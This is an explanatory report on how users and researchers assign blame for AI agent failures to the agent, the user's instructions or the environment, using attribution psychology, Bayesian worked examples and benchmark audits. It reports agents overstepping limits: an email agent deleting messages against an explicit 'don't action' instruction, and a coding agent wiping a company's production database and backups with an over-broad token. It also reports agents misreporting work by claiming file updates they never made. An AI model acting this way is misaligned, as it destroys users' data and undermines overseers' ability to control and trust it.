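# Who gets blamed when an AI agent's task fails: the agent, the instructions or the environment

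## What does it mean to blame the agent, the instructions or the environment?

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it carry out a task over many steps using tools, files and websites. People use agents to book travel, write code, sort email and run office processes. Delegation means giving an agent the authority to carry out such a task, including choices about how to do it. When the result is wrong, the person who delegated the task has to work out why, usually without having watched the work. The cause may lie in the agent, the instructions or the environment. The instructions are everything the user told the agent about the task, including standing rules, as well as what the user left unsaid. The environment is the websites, services, data, permissions and chance events that neither the agent nor the instructions determine. Psychologists call a person's judgement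 of what caused an outcome an attribution. They have studied attributions since the mid-twentieth century, mostly in people explaining their own or other people's successes and failures.

### From request to result

A user might write to an agent, "book me a cheap flight to Boston for the conference on the 12th". The agent's software passes this sentence to the language model, along with any standing rules and a list of available tools. The model produces a tool call, such as a search on a travel site with a date and two airports. The software runs the search and adds the site's response to the model's input. This cycle repeats until the model writes a final message to the user. The trace is the recorded sequence of steps, tool calls and results.

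The request leaves most decisions open, including whether to fly on the 12th or the evening before, how much convenience to give up for a lower fare, whether to look up the conference programme, and whether to check with the user before paying. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, a study of Reddit users' complaints about agents, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) regard this discretion as unavoidable because people delegate in short, loose sentences. They add that the agent also decides how to report its actions, and that report may be all the user reads.

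How much more a user can see depends on the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of public documentation for 30 prominent agents, found that 10 offered detailed traces with visible reasoning, while 6 showed only summarized reasoning. Two of the five browser agents gave users no way to step in once a task had started. None of these counts come from tests, and products change quickly. Even a complete trace may not help much. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes traces as often too long and complex for people without technical training.

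The alternative is to trust the agent's own summary, which can be wrong. About 10% of the 6,623 failure descriptions that Mittal and colleagues extracted from Reddit involved an agent reporting actions it had not taken. In one, a user found that one of the 15 files an agent claimed to have updated had not changed. They also showed failure scenarios to 73 experienced users, who expected the most severe kinds of failure to be the hardest to notice.

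Some products ask users to approve individual steps, but people stop reading the requests and so don't stay informed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of permission prompts. In a company-commissioned experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. In August 2026 Anthropic made automated checking of steps the default on most of its Claude Code plans, so many users no longer see these prompts.

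### Three accounts of one late flight

Suppose the user's session in Boston starts at 10 a.m. on the 12th, and the agent books a flight that lands at 1 p.m. That booking could have come about in at least three different ways.

*The agent.* The user had attached the conference programme, with the 10 a.m. session marked. The agent opened the file, then sorted the flights by price and booked the cheapest one on the 12th without checking its arrival time against the programme.

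The instructions are to blame if the user never mentioned the session and the conference website gave only the dates, the 12th to the 14th. An afternoon arrival on the opening day would then have looked acceptable. The request would be an underspecified instruction, because it left open a choice that success depended on.

The *environment* is to blame in this case. The user stated the session time, and the agent picked a flight that the travel site listed as landing at 8:15 a.m. The airline had rescheduled the flight a week earlier, but the site still showed the old time.

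The user misses the session in every version, but one can tell the versions apart by changing a single element and keeping the others the same. If a competent agent with the same instructions and data would have got the user there on time, the agent fell short. If one more sentence from the user would have fixed the booking, the instructions were a cause, and if an accurate timetable would have fixed it, the environment was. If more than one of these changes would have been enough, the failure has more than one cause. People can still disagree about what a competent agent would do and how much a user should have to spell out.

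### Boundary cases

Blame for the missing session time depends on whether the agent could have found it or should have asked. If only the user knew the time and the agent had no good reason to ask, the instructions are at fault. If the session was in the user's calendar and the agent had access to it, the agent is at fault, because a competent agent would have looked. The agent is also at fault if it had good reason to ask and did not. Mittal and colleagues have a category for agents that take consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without checking (4.2% of the descriptions) and another for agents that ask when they should have carried on (1.2%), so users do not want a question about every gap. Developers also cannot blame the user for every omission, because *The 2025 AI Agent Index* includes only systems able to handle underspecified instructions, and this ability is a large part of what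 makes them useful.

Stale data from a website counts as an environment failure, provided that nothing the agent saw revealed the problem. If the agent saw a notice on the page that times had changed, or a different arrival time on the airline's own site, then ignoring the conflict was the agent's failure. The method that Vineis and colleagues propose keeps what the agent sent to a tool separate from what the tool returned, so a reader of the trace could see that 8:15 a.m. came from the travel site rather than the model. But the trace alone cannot show whether 8:15 matched the airline's actual schedule.

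An agent can also lose an instruction partway through a task. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages anyway. In posts reproduced in Willison (2026), Yue explained that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier text to fit the model's limited working memory, and that her instruction was lost in the process. Since an agent is the model and its software together, this counts as a failure of the agent rather than of the instructions.

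The case is still not fully settled. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had tried to remove older instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and that she told another user she might have missed one. If she did, the instructions would be a contributing cause. The agent also said afterwards, when asked, that it remembered the rule and had violated it, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), which fits poorly with the rule having been lost.

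Permissions are part of the environment under the definition above, but an overly wide permission does no damage until an agent uses it. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms, deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent used an access token, a digital key to PocketOS's hosting service, Railway. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes PocketOS founder Jer Crane as saying that the company had created the token to manage web domains and had no idea it could also delete stored data. The agent and the environment were both causes, since the data would have survived if the agent had not issued the command, and the command would have failed if the token had covered only domains.

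Who made the permission so wide is a separate question. PocketOS stored the token, but Crane says Railway did not warn how much access it gave. Other users widen permissions knowingly. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. In those cases the permission is still part of the environment, but much of the responsibility for it lies with the user.

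### Cause, fault, blame and liability

A cause is something that made a difference to the outcome. It is also at fault if it fell short of a standard it should have met. In all three versions of the Boston story, the agent's choice of flight was a cause of the late arrival, but that choice was a fault only when the agent had the programme and ignored it. If a storm closed the airport, the storm would be a cause, but nothing would be at fault.

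Blame is a person's judgement that something caused a bad outcome and is at fault for it. The judgement is a misattribution when it does not match what caused the failure, as when a user blames the travel site for an arrival time that the agent never checked. Jia, Wu and Sundar, in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, name causality and intention as the two factors that affect blame. Both are easy to apply to a careless colleague, but with software, people may agree that it caused the damage and disagree about whether it can intend anything.

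Yue's case shows that who gets blamed for a failure can differ from what caused it. She called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to SmarterArticles, although by her own explanation the software had lost an instruction she had given. That runs against the self-serving bias, the tendency to credit oneself for success and blame failure on something else. She may have meant that an expert should not have trusted the agent with a real inbox, which criticizes the decision to delegate but doesn't explain why the instruction disappeared.

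Liability is a legal duty to bear the loss. Statutes, contracts and courts determine who is liable, and they can hold a party liable that did nothing wrong or excuse one that was at fault. If the travel site's terms disclaim errors in its timetable, the Boston user may have to pay for a new ticket even though the site was at fault. A company's repairs after an accident do not settle liability either. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway added a 48-hour delay to deletions of the kind the agent had triggered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* treated Railway's explanation as an apparent admission of some culpability, but a company may fix its product without accepting that it owes anyone money.

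### Heider's distinction and Weiner's three dimensions

The psychology of attribution starts from Fritz Heider's 1958 statement that people take the result of an action to depend on "factors within the person and factors within the environment". Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, quotes the line as Heider's most fundamental causal distinction. A student who fails an exam may have lacked ability or effort, which are internal causes, or may have had bad luck or a poor teacher, which are external ones.

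Delegation complicates this distinction because it involves two actors. A vague request and a website's outdated timetable are both external to the agent. For the user, the request is internal, while the agent and the timetable are external. A user who concludes "it wasn't me" therefore still has to decide whether to blame the agent or the website. Heider's "environment" is also broader than the term as used here, because it includes everything outside the person whose action is being explained.

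Bernard Weiner, an American psychologist, argued that the division between internal and external causes, which he called locus, was too coarse. Ability and effort are both internal, but ability tends to last while effort comes and goes, so he and his colleagues added stability, which is whether a cause is lasting or temporary. They also added controllability, because people can choose to increase their effort but mostly cannot choose their mood or how tired they are. In a later review, Weiner (2018) noted that one must say who has the control, since a roommate can control noise that the student cannot. He also observed that people do not usually assign blame for causes that nobody could have controlled.

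The table applies the dimensions to typical agent failures, with locus seen from the agent's side.

| Failure | Source | Locus | Stability | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model tends to pick the lowest fare and overlook arrival times | Agent | Internal | Stable until the developer changes the agent | Developer |
| The model misreads one arrival time that it normally reads correctly | Agent | Internal | Unstable | Developer, in part |
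| The software drops a rule during a long task | Agent | Internal | Stable for long tasks, absent in short ones | Developer |
| The user leaves out the session time | Instructions | External | Stable if a habit, unstable if a lapse | User |
| An access token allows far more than the task needs | Environment | External | Stable until somebody narrows it | Service, or a user who knew |
| The travel site shows an old timetable | Environment | External | Depends on how often the site updates | Site operator |
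| A storm delays the flight | Environment | External | Unstable | Nobody |

People can dispute some of these placements, as Weiner expected. Some people see luck as a passing event, while others see it as a lasting trait of lucky people. Similarly, one user may dismiss a misread arrival time as a fluke, while another takes it as proof that agents cannot read timetables.

### Why stability matters

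What the user should do next depends on the stability of the cause, because a lasting cause is likely to make the task fail again. Psychologists did not always separate stability from locus, which is whether a cause is internal or external. Julian Rotter found that people revise their expectations more after tasks of skill than after games of chance, and he attributed the difference to skill being internal and luck external. Weiner pointed out that skill also lasts longer than luck, and argued that this explained the difference. People who attribute a failure to a stable cause become more certain that it will happen again, whether they see the cause as internal or external.

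Weiner listed a dozen laboratory and questionnaire studies that report this link. He granted that none was definitive, and the list is a selection of supporting results, not a full record of tests. The closest parallel to a failed booking is Valerie Folkes's 1984 research on consumers, which Weiner also cites. Buyers who attributed a faulty product to a bad company expected more trouble and wanted their money back. Those who attributed it to a bad shipment expected the next item to be fine and preferred an exchange. Both causes lie outside the buyer, so locus cannot explain the difference.

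The Boston user faces a similar choice. If they think the agent generally ignores arrival times, they will book the next trip by hand. If they suspect the timetable was outdated, they may use the agent again but check the time with the airline. If they notice that their request left out the session time, they will include it in the next one. A user who blames the wrong cause may give up a capable agent or see the same failure again.

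Weiner's principle concerns perceived stability, however, and users can misjudge how stable an agent's weakness is. Yue's instruction worked well on a small test inbox before it failed on the real one. If compaction was the cause, the weakness had been there all along but would appear only with a large enough inbox, so repeated successes on small tasks could not have revealed it. Under Harold Kelley's covariation principle, people trace an effect to whatever varies along with it. A user would therefore suspect the size of the inbox, but only if they had seen both results and thought to compare them.

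## What can a user infer from a failed result alone?

Most users have only one result to go on. For the Boston traveller, it is a flight that landed after the session had begun. All three accounts of the booking end with that late arrival, so it favours none of them. In *The processes of causal attribution*, Kelley (1973) distinguished people who have seen an effect several times from those who have seen it once. The first group can apply the covariation principle, looking for what is present when the effect occurs and absent when it does not. The second must rely on what they already believe about what causes such effects.

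Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows why. Each possible cause starts with a prior, the probability the user gave it before seeing the evidence. It also has a likelihood, the probability of seeing that evidence if this were the true cause. The revised probability, or posterior, is:

posterior = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all the causes)

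If a failed result is equally likely whether the fault lies with the agent, the instructions or the environment, it doesn't change how probable each cause is. So a user who already distrusted agents will blame the agent, and one who knows they write hasty requests will blame the request. A user who stops delegating at this point will get no further evidence about the cause.

Some failed results contain a clue to the cause. Say a flight lands at 1 p.m., too late for the user's session, but the booking confirmation lists an 8:15 a.m. arrival. The most likely cause is a wrong timetable, because an agent that ignored the session time, or was never given it, would probably have booked a flight listed as landing at 1 p.m. Without such a detail, the user has to run the task again with something changed to get more evidence.

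### Kelley's three comparisons

Cheng and Novick (1990), in *A Probabilistic Contrast Model of Causal Induction*, describe the three comparisons that Kelley proposed for applying the covariation principle. Consensus is whether other people respond to the same thing in the same way, distinctiveness is whether the person responds differently to other things, and consistency is whether the person responds to the same thing in the same way on other occasions.

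Kelley predicted that people would blame the person when consensus and distinctiveness are low and consistency is high, as when only one student fails an exam, that student also fails other exams, and the student fails this one every time. When all three are high, he predicted that people would blame the thing the person is responding to. When only distinctiveness is high, he predicted that they would blame the circumstances of the occasion.

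The user can run each comparison as a test, with the agent in place of the person and the booking task in place of the exam. The user can ask the agent to stop before paying so that it doesn't buy a ticket during any test.

| Comparison | Test | If the test fails too | If the test succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Give the same request to a different agent | Suspect the task | Suspect the first agent |
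| Distinctiveness | Give the same agent a different booking | Suspect the agent | Suspect the original task |
| Consistency | Run the same request again | Suspect a lasting cause | Suspect a passing cause or chance |

"The task" still combines two of the three sources, the user's wording and the website. To separate them, the user has to try the same wording on another travel site or reword the request on the same one. The consensus test can also be wrong, because two products may run on the same language model and share its faults.

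People tend to underuse consensus. Cheng and Novick describe a 1972 experiment by Leslie McArthur in which consistency accounted for 41% of the variation in how often participants blamed circumstances, while consensus accounted for only 6% of the variation in how often they blamed the person. Users who reason the same way will learn less than they could from trying a second agent.

Cheng and Novick doubted that this was irrational. Kelley's comparisons cover only part of what a person needs to know, and people fill in the rest with assumptions. For example, a user may know that a second agent also failed at the Boston booking but not whether that agent can book any flight. When Cheng and Novick took the missing information into account in their own experiment, they found no bias in how people reasoned.

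If every agent fails on every booking, every time, nothing varies with the failure, so the covariation principle supports no conclusion. Yet 45% of McArthur's participants blamed the person in the equivalent case, and a user might likewise blame agents in general. But the user's own way of writing requests has also stayed the same and could be the cause. The user could find out only by trying a request that somebody else wrote.

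### A worked example

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the late flight had exactly one cause. The user starts with a probability of 0.30 that the agent was the cause, 0.50 that the instructions were and 0.20 that the environment was. They rerun the same request, and it fails again. They then add the session time to the request, and it succeeds.

| | Agent | Instructions | Environment |
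|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the same request fails again | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Posterior after the second failure | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Chance that the reworded request succeeds | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Posterior after the success | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.06 |

The likelihoods describe an agent that is careless about half the time, a request that nearly always goes wrong until someone fixes it, and a website fault that has usually cleared by the next attempt. For the second failure, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.15, 0.45 and 0.04, which sum to 0.64. Dividing each product by 0.64 gives the posteriors in the third row. These become the priors for the next step, which works the same way.

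The second failure was stronger evidence against the instructions than the successful rewording. If the user had reworded the request without first repeating it, the success would have raised the probability that the instructions were at fault only from 0.50 to 0.59, because a reworded request would often have succeeded even if the cause had been a careless agent or a temporary website fault. If the unchanged request had succeeded on the second try, that probability would have fallen to 0.14.

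Even after both tests, the user's conclusion depends on their priors. Given the same evidence, a user who starts with a 0.70 probability that the agent is to blame, 0.20 for the instructions and 0.10 for the environment ends up with about 0.50 for the agent and 0.46 for the instructions.

The result also depends on how long the website's error lasts. A timetable that stays wrong all week would make the repeat run fail as reliably as a bad request would. If the likelihood of a second failure with the environment at fault were 0.9 instead of 0.2, the probability that the environment was at fault would be 0.23 after that failure, rather than 0.06. A repeat run can separate lasting causes from temporary ones, but not two lasting causes from each other.

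### How randomness weakens the tests

A language model chooses each next word partly at random, so the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed. Setting the model's temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero does not remove all the variation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists remaining sources such as rounding in the arithmetic and the number of other requests the server is handling.

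In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a set of desktop computing tasks. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times, so on about 42% of the tasks, whether a user saw a success or a failure would have depended on the run.

Newer models can also pass a task on one run and fail it on another. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia et al., 2026) examined five runs per task for five agents, including ones built on Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on a set of command-line tasks. Depending on the agent, 27% to 42% of the tasks had both passes and failures.

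Other results vary less between runs. In *ContractBench* (2026), 86.6% of model-task pairs gave the same result on every run, and eight of the 33 tasks accounted for most of the variation. However, that test used a simulated clock and a temperature of zero, conditions that a live travel site doesn't provide. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), one model passed all three runs or failed all three on 93% of database tasks, while two others did so on 78–79%. How much a repeat run reveals therefore depends heavily on the agent and the task.

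Randomness can also mislead people who investigate only after a failure. On a second set of tasks, representing professional work, Sediqin and colleagues compared each agent's original run with later repeats. When the original run had failed and the results varied, it tended to be worse than the repeats. This is regression to the mean, which happens because a bad run is partly due to bad luck that usually does not recur. A user who rewords a request after a failure will therefore often see an improvement that the new wording did not cause.

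Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the task descriptions to state exactly what counted as success, and compared this with letting the agent retry up to five times without specific feedback. The table gives average success rates.

| Model | Original wording | Clarified wording | Plain retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 64.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 73.2% |
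| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 62.3% |

Clearer wording helped every model, so vague instructions were a cause of failure. But retrying worked about as well as rewording for Claude and better for Kimi, so a success after rewording is only weak evidence that the wording was at fault. The comparison somewhat favours retrying, because retrying allowed extra attempts.

Even if rewording a request really does change the result, the original may have contained enough information. Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models paraphrased instructions with the same meaning as the originals, and many of the models performed worse on them. If a booking succeeds after the user adds the session time, the added fact may have helped, or the agent may be sensitive to phrasing, which is a weakness of the agent.

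Conversely, inconsistent results don't prove that the agent is at fault. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, using simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. The details the agents passed to their tools overlapped less from run to run on ambiguous requests (0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on clearly specified tasks (0.72). A vague request leaves the agent more ways to proceed, and if it chooses among them at random, a fault in the instructions can look like a fault in the agent. The models were older ones, and only four of the tasks were ambiguous.

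More runs help identify the cause. Suppose the Boston user tries each wording three times, and the original fails every time while the new one always succeeds. With the first set of priors and likelihoods, the probability that the instructions were at fault rises to 0.98. Six runs are a lot of work for one flight, though, and the calculation assumes that the runs are independent given the cause, which is doubtful if the agent reads the same timetable on the same afternoon each time.

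### When there is more than one cause

The posteriors in the worked example add up to 1 because the example allowed only one cause. They are degrees of belief about which cause it was, so 0.79 does not mean the instructions deserve 79% of the blame. Real failures can have several causes, and finding one affects how people think about the others.

Kelley called this effect discounting. *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) illustrates it with a homeowner who finds the lawn wet and assumes the new sprinklers worked. After learning that it rained overnight, the homeowner becomes less sure, although rain does not stop sprinklers from working.

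Some of this loss of confidence is justified. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the request left out the session time and, independently, a 0.2 chance that the timetable is outdated. Suppose also that either fault guarantees a late arrival and nothing else can cause one. The chance of a late arrival is then 0.6, and a late arrival raises the probability that the request was faulty from 0.5 to 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. If the user then learns that the timetable was outdated, that probability should return to 0.5, because the timetable is enough to explain the delay. It should not fall below 0.5, because an outdated timetable is no evidence that the request included the session time.

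People can discount one cause too much when they learn of another. Shaklee and Fischhoff (1978), in *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, gave 165 people short descriptions of everyday events, such as a woman donating $25 to cancer research, with possible reasons for each. Mentioning a second possible reason barely changed people's estimates of the probability that the first had contributed. When they learned that the second reason had definitely contributed, their estimates for the first fell in 44 of 48 comparisons, by 0.12 on average. Shaklee and Fischhoff concluded that people look for one sufficient cause and then discount the rest.

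A user who has found one fault can fix it and run the task again before ruling out other causes. If the task still fails, something else was wrong too. If it succeeds, a second fault may still have contributed to the first failure, as the first of two cases shows.

In the first case, the user asks for a flight "for the conference next week" without giving the date, and the agent guesses the wrong day instead of asking. Either an exact date or a clarifying question would have prevented the failure. In the second case, the airline rejects the booking because the user misspelled the traveller's name and the travel site offered a seat that had already been sold. The airline checks both at the same time, and either problem alone would have caused the rejection.

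Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way to measure how much each cause mattered. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. Their example is an election with 11 voters. If the result is 6–5, any one of the winner's supporters could have changed it by switching sides, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the result is 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

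| | Missing date and no question | Misspelled name and sold seat |
|---|---|---|
| Fix only the instructions | Succeeds | Fails |
| Fix only the other fault | Succeeds | Fails |
| Fix both | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Other changes needed (k) | 0 | 1 |
| Responsibility of each fault | 1 | 1/2 |
| Total | 2, or 200% | 1, or 100% |

The totals differ because the measure rates each cause separately, by how close it was to deciding the outcome by itself, rather than dividing a fixed amount of responsibility among the causes. In the 11–0 election, the ratings add up to 11/6, or about 183%. If the percentages for the agent, the user and the website had to sum to 100, the user in the first case would receive a smaller share merely because the agent could also have prevented the failure.

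Changing one thing at a time misleads the user in both cases. Adding the missing date fixes the booking, so the user blames the instructions and never learns that the agent should have asked for it. The rejected booking still fails if the user corrects only the name, so they may wrongly conclude that the name was never a problem.

The order of events can also change the answer. If the airline had checked the seat first and stopped there, it would never have checked the name, and the misspelling's responsibility would be 0. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which two children throw rocks at a bottle and one rock arrives first. The child whose rock broke the bottle scores either 1 or 1/2, depending on which hypothetical situations the model allows, and the other scores 0, so the total can be as low as 50%. The user would need to see the steps to know which case applied, and the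 rejection alone may not show them.

People may blame one cause more than another even when the two have equal scores. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causality that takes into account what is normal, because this affects which causes people pick out. For example, someone who expects agents to ask about missing dates may name only the agent's silence as the cause.

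Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which takes into account what somebody knew before acting. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the person thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. If the user believed there was an 80% chance that the agent would ask for a missing date, leaving it out has a degree of blame of 0.2 (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0), although its degree of responsibility for the failure is 1. The formula can instead use what the user should have believed. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions that were available, so the degree of blame is not enough to determine who deserves moral blame.

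## Why do agents fail, and can the cause be found when every step is recorded?

Unlike the Boston user, researchers who study agent failures can usually see the full trace and often a known correct answer. Their classifications are therefore the best available standard for judging whether users blame the right cause. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check of each result, such as comparing the agent's answer with a stored one or running tests on its code. Any result that does not pass counts as a failure, even if the check is wrong.

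### How often the agent was at fault

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each labelled every run, using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people, who saw neither the models' labels nor each other's, then labelled 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed.

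| Benchmark | Runs | Agent failed | Check rejected a correct result | Task was impossible as set up | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena (office software) | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench (live web) | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
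| All | 150 | 122 (81%) | 16 (11%) | 7 (5%) | 5 (3%) |

The agent was at fault in about four out of five failed runs. Among the exceptions, a WebArena agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was scored as failing. An OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from the next. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of failures that were wrongly scored is 10% to 22%.

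Dong and colleagues had no separate category for unclear instructions. Their figures probably understate how often instructions cause failures in everyday use, because benchmark designers check their task descriptions more carefully than most people check their requests.

Of the 122 real agent failures, only 17 came from mistakes in carrying out a sound plan, such as clicking the wrong button. In 36, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked the same button 27 times while the page showed "No Results". In another 20, the agent kept repeating a plan that was not working, and in 18 it broke a requirement stated in the task.

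In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) puts more weight on causes outside the model. After reviewing 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, Jarmak concluded that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. The two findings are compatible because Jarmak's "system" includes the software that runs the model and manages its memory, which this report counts as part of the agent.

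### Vague instructions and broken tests scored as agent failures

Coding benchmarks offer better evidence about instructions, because auditors can compare a task's description with its tests. SWE-Bench Pro consists of 731 tasks from real software projects. The agent reads a description and changes the code, and then hidden tests grade the result. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision for which 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspect tasks. The revision repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%).

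| Main defect | Tasks repaired or removed | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading program or environment | 247 | Correct work can fail |
| Tests require something the description never states | 141 | Correct work can fail |
| Tests miss part of the task or check incidental details | 34 | Incomplete work can pass |
| Description gives away the solution or the tests | 22 | Task is too easy |
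| Description contradicts the tests | 15 | Correct work can fail |
| Other | 21 | Mixed |

The 66% is not the share of failures wrongly blamed on agents, because some of the defects helped agents pass and a fault in a grading file does not affect every run.

One task asked for a program to list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden tests included an application whose name the program could not read, and the expected output was "Sample", its folder name without the ending ".app". The description never mentioned removing the ending. Agents reported "Sample.app" or an error text, and every run failed. After engineers added the missing rule, all five systems they tested solved the task. The 27 tasks with repaired descriptions include 18 that no earlier setup had solved, and every frontier system now solves 15 of them. The grading programs changed too, so the new wording may not explain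 all of the improvement.

A hidden test is like an expectation that a user never stated, such as the 10 a.m. session in Boston. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the failure to the agent if it runs out of time because of an inefficient strategy, and to the task if the agent would have to guess what the tests require. Dan and colleagues went further and checked each repair by hand. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote code from the new description alone, and they kept the repair only if that code passed. This comes close to testing whether a competent agent could have succeeded with the same instructions.

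Auditors who only read a task's files miss some of its faults. For example, an instruction can look complete until a capable agent interprets it in another reasonable way. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a tool that also examines the programs agents wrote, because these can expose faults that are invisible in the task files, such as a test that rejects a correct answer for being listed in a different order. Dan and colleagues had a language model study failed runs from four agent setups, and the model flagged 39 tasks that a comparison of task descriptions with tests had missed.

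In other cases, faulty grading fails a run even though the agent's work was fine. The old grading program for SWE-Bench Pro could not install its tests if the agent had edited one of the same files, even when the task called for that edit. This caused 44 failed runs across two models, and none failed that way after the repair.

OpenAI also audited SWE-Bench Pro, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. This is consistent with the 66%, which counts every task that got its own repair, however small. Only months earlier, OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro to replace SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 coding tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that 59.4% of 138 audited problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. OpenAI had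 picked problems that its models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark would be lower. But a user who investigates only failures selects tasks in the same way.

The flaws in SWE-bench Verified complicate a large study of why coding agents fail. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the benchmark's 500 tasks. There were 55 tasks that no agent solved, and 12 of these needed only a small change to one file. The best agent found the right file in all 12 and edited it in ten. The paper concluded that the agents did not understand how the software fitted together. In one task, a plotting program doubled an image's resolution each time someone saved and reopened it, and fixing this correctly required knowing that the program stored the original resolution elsewhere.

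That explanation is plausible for the plotting program, but an unfair test would also make every agent fail. The 12 unsolved tasks had an average of 2.42 tests to satisfy, compared with 1.24 for similar tasks that every agent solved, which is consistent with either explanation. Many of the agents are also old by the standards of late 2026. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks.

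Agents often fail even when their instructions are complete. In Feng, Wu and colleagues' *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), 12 models worked on 61 programming tasks, each of which had a working reference solution and human-reviewed tests. When the models received every requirement at the start, they completed 40.3% of the runs. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 59.0%. Since the requirements were complete and achievable, most of those failures were the agents' fault.

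The same models completed 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages, and 64.1% when the user also reported faults. Staging gave them extra turns as well as a narrower focus, so the gain does not prove that long instructions were the problem. Even with fault reports, only 15.4% of the stages that failed at first became fully correct within two corrections. So if an agent fails again after a user clarifies a request, the clarification was not necessarily too vague.

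### Finding the decisive step

Automated failure attribution uses software, usually a language model, to find the point in a trace where a failed agent went wrong. Most of the research concerns teams of agents that divide up a task. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the usual definition of a decisive error, which is one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones allowed to adjust. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts.

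Suppose that a team of agents books the Boston flight in five steps:

1. The planning agent notes that the session starts at 10 a.m.
2. The search agent lists flights with their arrival times.
3. The booking agent selects one that lands at 1 p.m.
4. The booking agent pays.
5. The planning agent reports success.

An annotator labels step 3 of a trace as the decisive error. The attribution tool then reads the trace without the label and selects a step. If it selects step 4, which the same agent took, the agent is right but the step is wrong, and if it selects step 5, which a different agent took, both are wrong. Step accuracy is the share of traces in which the tool selects the labelled step. Agent accuracy is the share in which it selects any step taken by the agent responsible for the labelled one.

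Under both measures, the fault must lie somewhere in the agents' work. The tool cannot report that the user left out the session time, so even a perfect score would not show whether the agent, the instructions or the environment was to blame.

Research in this field usually starts with Who&When, a 2025 collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) reports that the best method in the original study named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

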